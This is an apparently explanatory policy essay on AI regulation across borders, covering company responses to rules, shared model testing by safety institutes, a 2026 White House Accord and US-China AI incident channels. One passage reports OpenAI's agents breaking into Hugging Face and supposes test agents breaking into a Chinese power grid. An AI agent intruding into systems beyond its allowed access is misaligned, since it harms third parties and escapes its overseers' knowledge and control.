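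There is little evidence that developers have moved their headquarters because of AI rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. No large developer appears to have left California because of SB 53, but the law's requirements are light and it is less than a year old, so this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to licensing.

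Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on small products when they studied the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They estimated that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have deserved to disappear, since the law was meant to stop careless handling of data. Still, strict rules in one country are more likely to reduce the number of products and delay launches than to make companies move abroad.

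Researchers could measure whether a national rule delays access to foundation models by comparing when each major model became available in countries with and without the rule, before and after it began. If the typical delay in the regulated country grew from two weeks to three months while delays elsewhere stayed the same, the rule would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to count companies that were never founded, which is much harder, and to separate the effect of rules from that of taxes, energy prices and investors.

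### Tools that need partners

Testing is the easiest work to share. In November 2024 nine countries, including Kenya, Japan and the US, joined the EU in launching a network of AI safety institutes. Its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, found that small differences in method could change the results, so one country can't rely on another's test unless both know how the tests were run. If eight institutes each spent 480 weeks of work a year on the same ten models, they could divide the tasks and give each model 384 weeks of work, instead of the 48 each institute could give it alone. Each could also test models in its own languages, which developers often neglect. Secrecy limits this sharing, since a test like the US government's classified one of cyber abilities is of little use to a country that can't see the questions or the results.

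The White House Accord of September 2026 is a promise by six American companies to their own government. It gives foreign governments no right to see the audits, and no Chinese or European developer signed it. An importing country could still benefit by requiring signatories that bid for public contracts to show officials the auditor's findings. The accord's value depends on the quality of those audits. The administration's AI institutions are new. An executive order signed the same day as the accord led to a Super Intelligence Force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

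The US and China can settle some questions only by working together. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to start a regular dialogue on AI. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the call would help only if Washington already knew about the break-in, and OpenAI took days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end" of the line.

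After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's broader and vaguer account, published in the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, with no mention of the military. Neither account explains how either country would check the other's compliance.

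Rivalry over chips limits how far the US and China can cooperate. Three days before the meeting, the US announced its new chip rule, and China threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an incident, with a named office in each country to take the other's calls, would be a modest result, but other countries could copy it.
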